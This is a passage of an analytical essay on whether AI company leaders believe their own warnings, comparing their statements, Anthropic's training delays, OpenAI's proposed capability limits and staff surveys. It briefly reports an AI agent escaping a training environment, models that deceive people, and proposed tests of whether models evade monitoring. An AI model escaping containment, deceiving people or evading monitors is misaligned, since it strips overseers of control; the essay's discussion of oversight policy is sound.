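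The prospectus also presents rapid disruption as an attraction. Anthropic told investors that AI would quickly transform every sector of the economy, with a greater effect than electricity or the internet. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A month or so earlier, Amodei had been urging the industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would slow down only together with its competitors, which is how Mowshowitz understands the filing. But the public mostly heard about the need to slow down, while investors mostly heard about rapid progress.

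Anthropic had another reason to tell investors about its worries. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this obligation. Shareholders who have read about the dangers beforehand will find it harder to object if the company later gives up some profit to reduce them.

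### What each motive would predict

Executives reliably praise AI's abilities to buyers, but Amodei and Altman also mentioned the harm, which they would have left out if they mainly wanted to sell AI to businesses. Amodei's picture of employees who each produce ten times as much is a strong sales pitch. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has argued that executives also use such forecasts to help make them come true, since an executive who says everyone will use AI is trying to get people to use it. But Amodei mentioned disruption to the financiers, and Altman told Comyn that the risk to jobs might still materialize. Altman said people had accused him of fear-mongering, and he defended having raised the subject.

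If executives were trying to calm a hostile public, we would expect their most soothing statements when hostility was greatest. Axios noted that executives softened their language about jobs during "a surge in AI hate from consumers". In September 2026, millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, and Axios described the reaction as an online panic. Altman sounded soothing that month, saying that things had gone quite well so far, but Amodei wrote that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. A wish to calm the public could explain some of Altman's statements, but it does not explain Amodei's well.

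Regulation is harder to test as a motive because it is more flexible. Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal could say that licensing protects a large company from small competitors, and critics of his 2025 testimony could say that he wanted no rules at all. A theory that explains both a request for regulation and its rejection could explain almost anything. A more specific prediction is that he would propose whatever the people in power were already inclined to do. His two hearings fit that well, but they are only two cases, and his call for limits in November 2026 counts somewhat against it because the same president was still in office.

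Legal protection explains the wording of the prospectus better than any other motive, but it can't explain the speeches. Nobody had to give Axios an unemployment forecast or publish an essay about hijacked computers, and Anthropic itself says such statements increase its legal exposure. A company guided only by its lawyers would have kept quiet in public and put everything in the filing.

The remaining explanation is that the speaker has really changed his mind. In that case, he should give the new view to every audience, admit to the old one, and have evidence that arrived in between. Altman's retreat on jobs fits all three criteria well. He said he had been wrong, he repeated something similar to podcast listeners in August, and the entry-level losses he had expected "by now" had not appeared in the statistics.

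But the retreat also came while OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $1 trillion. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because preparations for a sale this large take many months, and almost anything Altman said in the first half of 2026 would have come shortly before it. The executives' later statements are better evidence. If they had softened their forecasts to help the sale, they should have kept them soft until it was over. Amodei was warning of lasting job losses again within weeks of Anthropic's draft filing, and he published his alarming September essay while the SEC was still reviewing it. The share sale is therefore a weak explanation for his softer remarks in May. It is still a possible explanation for Altman, who sounded relaxed about jobs as late as August, though by then he had good reason to, given the data.

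The audience generally seems to affect whether these men put gradual transition or rapid disruption first and, in Altman's case, which laws he supports. There is much less evidence that it affects what they predict.

### Whether the alarm is the sales pitch

Amodei thinks companies understate what is coming, but many critics accuse him of exaggerating it. He says they tell him, "You're just hyping it up." A warning that AI will replace half of a company's junior staff is also a claim that AI is good enough to replace them. The website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic and has helped set it apart from its competitors. That talk has attracted staff as well as customers. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the panic in September, had joined the company because of its reputation for safety.

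Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the alarm is exaggerated. According to Rogelberg, he believes that AI won't reduce the number of jobs and will reward employees who learn to use it. Nvidia sells the chips the others use to train their models, so Huang gains when customers are eager and governments are relaxed. That doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because they help to sell Claude should discount Huang's reassurances for the same reason. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, also rejects the "doom and gloom" about jobs, and he has invested in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

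The theory that these warnings are marketing best explains the ones about jobs. An employer may well buy a product because it could do the work of ten people, but it is hard to imagine one buying a product because it might cause human extinction. The theory's defenders can answer that warning of extinction advertises the product's power in general and makes the company look responsible. Perhaps it does, but it also invites regulation, frightens the public, and gives opposing lawyers statements to quote.

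In the May 2025 interview, Amodei also proposed a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He said this was obviously not in his economic interest. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so a 3% tax would have cost it about $500 million in three months. Congress is unlikely to pass such a tax, and proposing it is much cheaper than paying it, but someone interested only in publicity could have left it out.

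When critics call the warnings hype, Amodei replies that they should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but a dishonest salesman could say the same, so it isn't evidence that they are sincere.

Some critics think the leaders are sincere. Newport, a computer scientist, believes that agents built on language models can't by themselves become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. But he thinks Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as prophets of a new age. Pincus says, more gently, that people who build AI are so close to it that they lose perspective. If either is right, the leaders are mistaken rather than manipulative, and only evidence about AI can reveal the mistake, not a comparison of what they tell different audiences. Progress in 2026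 has made Newport's view of AI's limits harder to defend than it was a year ago.

### The trouble with hand-picked quotations

For each statement in the two tables, either a journalist chose to report it or the speaker chose to publish it. Both choices favor striking remarks, and a striking remark to one audience is easy to contrast with a bland one to another.

Suppose an executive gives ten talks to senators and ten to investors, and each talk has a 20% chance of including an alarming statement, regardless of audience. The chance that at least one of the Senate talks includes one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and at least one of the investor talks will almost certainly be calm. A critic could therefore find quotations suggesting that he frightens politicians and soothes investors about nine times in ten, even though the audience made no difference. The chance of finding quotations that suggest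 the opposite pattern is the same.

A systematic study would avoid this by collecting everything each executive said in public over a fixed period. The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as a warning or a reassurance, then remove any clue to the audience and have several people rate each passage independently. They would also separate prepared remarks from answers, because Blumenthal's question steered Altman towards jobs and Cruz's steered him towards Europe. Questioners have the least influence on opening statements, since the speaker decides what goes into them. In his two Senate opening statements, Altman spoke of "serious risks" in 2023 and of "incredibly positive" changes in 2025.

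## What the companies' conduct suggests they believe

Conduct should be better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than their speeches, provided that a company expecting a gradual transition would act differently from one expecting rapid disruption. This is because an executive can adjust a speech to suit the listeners, but giving up part of a lead over competitors sets the company back just as much whoever is listening.

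A company that trusted Altman's 2025 forecast would release its models after ordinary checks and immediately use each one to help build the next. It would still spend money on safety, as carmakers do, but it would see no benefit in limiting AI's abilities. A company that believed the warnings would hold back models it didn't understand, let outsiders check its work and ask for laws that slowed every company, including itself. It might even stop building new models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done some things that fit the forecast and some that fit the warnings.

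### Anthropic's waits and its delay

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing" AI, meaning slowing it down without halting it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now study those faults directly. He believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

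Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who have roughly an employee's access and can check whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress, which would need government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. He wanted governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states as well.

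In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for legislation and some steps that Anthropic would take by itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. He proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and give an agency the power to lengthen it. The wait lengthens each cycle of AI self-improvement, and he compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

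Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

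Forecasters have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both used models from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, so their results are not independent.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
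|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The waits delay superintelligence so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. For waits of between 14 and 60 days, each extra day delays superintelligence by about two days. If that rate held for longer waits, even a one-year delay would require waiting about six months after every model. Lifland's estimate of the effect of the six-week delay in pretraining is smaller still, at two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates it. Anthropic's researchers kept working during those weeks.

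The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer of 14 days. He calculated that if Anthropic lost control of its AI after six more generations, and nothing at all happened during each 14-day wait, the public would gain only 84 days (6 × 14). In September he had compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate than 50, and that the driver should stop the car.

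His arithmetic is more favorable to Anthropic than the forecasters' models are, so he is right that 14 days would not provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. That doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves his own warnings, because he asked for a much longer wait if the law imposed it on everyone, as a worried man in a race would. The six-week delay is better evidence than the 14 days, since neither a rule nor an accident forced it. A reader who replied to StanislavKrym thought the essay contained other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

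It is less clear how costly the delay was. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Reuters reported a rise of about 8% in Anthropic's shares in early trading on the day the essay appeared. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard the announcement as a disaster.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They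 also concede that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

They also called it "imperative" to go on building smarter AI. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this equivalent to having no limits.

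Altman can expect an uneventful transition and still see a need for limits, because he may think the limits will make it uneventful. In that case, his forecast depends on limits that nobody has agreed to yet.

This explanation fits what he said in late 2026 better than what he wrote in 2025. *The Gentle Singularity* does not call for a ceiling on AI's abilities, and a month before it appeared he had told senators that a heavy-handed prior-approval process would be disastrous. Requiring companies to demonstrate safeguards before they pass a threshold is not very different from prior approval, although he now wants the companies to agree on this requirement among themselves. On 18 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. The simplest explanation is that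 he had become less confident that the transition would go smoothly without limits.

OpenAI said in the post that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. The pause is weaker evidence of belief in the warnings than Anthropic's delay, because a company that didn't fear superintelligence would also stop to investigate an escape.

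Altman and Brockman suggested measuring how close a model is to a limit by its perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came in position i, its average loss over N words is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict.

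Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected to loss as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Much of the recent progress has come from that stage.

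*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 in OpenAI's units, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 scores only 137 despite its lower loss of about 0.876. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also feared that companies would respond to such a limit by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. He would rather combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

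Kaplan's objection is good, and it leaves the two companies without an agreed measure. But both published data that AI companies normally keep secret. Pachocki admitted that publishing it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Neither company needed to publish the data to appear responsible, since few members of the public will look at a loss curve.

### Signs of haste

Some of the companies' other decisions are harder to reconcile with the warnings. According to the Center for AI Safety, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). The delay in November shows that the company will still sometimes hold back on its own. But managers choose a voluntary delay only when they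 think the company can tolerate it, and a commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. A company could want that money either to profit from a gentle transition or to stay ahead in a dangerous race. Amodei announced the delay in pretraining 11 days after the sale, when the company already had the money.

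OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. A company that took the warnings seriously might instead have named the conditions it would have to meet first and left the date open. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, Pachocki answers that the hard part of automating research is not "getting there" but doing so in a way that keeps people involved. Publishing a date also gives governments some warning.

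The companies' spending on computing is ambiguous evidence of what they believe, because they need chips to serve customers as well as to train new models. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outside estimates had assumed. Better methods account for more of the progress than people thought, and a company can speed up work on them without building anything that outsiders would notice.

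The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center had also organized the 2023 warning that Amodei signed. The new statement's signers declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The Center added that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

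The critics object to different things. Some want AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, presumably doesn't mind the racing. The accusation also doesn't imply that Anthropic's leaders are lying about the danger. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, described a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". People can convince themselves of that only if they take the danger seriously and think they are the right people to handle it.

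### Why racing is weak evidence of belief

Amodei replies to such critics that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that it is possible to build it safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. He also believes the company makes its competitors more careful. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI argues that cautious companies will be left behind without shared rules.

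Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it stays in the race and 22% if it leaves and less careful companies take the lead. If it cared only about human survival, it would stay. A company that put the chance at 1% either way would also stay, to make money. An outsider would see the same hiring, chip purchases and new models in both cases.

The difference between 20% and 22% is the weak point of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's effort to lead also pushes others to race, which could turn the 20% into 24%. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still set an example. The estimate also comes from people who would lose a fortune if it supported the opposite conclusion. And although Anthropic and OpenAI could both be more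 careful than some third company, at most one of them can be more careful than the other.

Häggström rejects the whole calculation because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Lifland makes a more practical objection, that the companies' reply treats their rivals' behavior as fixed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. These are good arguments that the companies are acting wrongly, but they don't show that the companies disbelieve their own warnings.

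An outsider can learn little about what a company's leaders believe from seeing the company race. Suppose an observer thinks the leaders are equally likely to believe the warnings of rapid disruption or the forecast of a gradual transition. Suppose also that leaders who believe the warnings would race 90% of the time, and leaders who believe the forecast would always race. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the company race should lower their estimate of the chance that its leaders believe the warnings from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

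A delay is stronger evidence that a leader is worried if it hurts the company. For an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a leader is worried, a delay raises that chance to 86% if 30% of worried leaders would delay a model and only 5% of the others would. But if delays are good publicity, so that 20% of unworried leaders would order one too, the chance rises only to 60%. The strength of the evidence from Anthropic's six-week delay therefore depends on how much the company actually lost by it.

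Requests for binding rules can be more informative than either, because a company in a race should want a rule that slows everybody if it is worried and resist one if it isn't. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. He also thinks that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, a position that could cost his own company money. However, the charge that Anthropic lobbied against safety bills suggests that it is less worried. OpenAI's proposal is hard to judge because it doesn't yet contain a number.

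### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees' views are another clue, since employees see unreleased models and have less reason than a chief executive to choose their words carefully. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

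The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

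The researchers then fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% using the public's answers and 17.1% using the staff's. An economy that kept growing at 17.1% a year would double in about four and a half years, which is slightly slower than the pace in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff and several times faster than Americans are used to.

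These answers count against the theory that people inside the company privately think the talk of rapid change is hype. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because people who expect little from AI seldom apply to Anthropic, and those who work there may have absorbed the company's view. Many presumably also stood to gain from the share sale a month after the survey came out. The researchers asked about abilities, work and the economy, so the published findings don't show whether the staff expect the change to be manageable or dangerous.

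A letter from employees of AI companies bears more directly on that question. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most of its signers want better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence and a singularity in 2027. Because they chose to sign, their views may not match those of colleagues who didn't.
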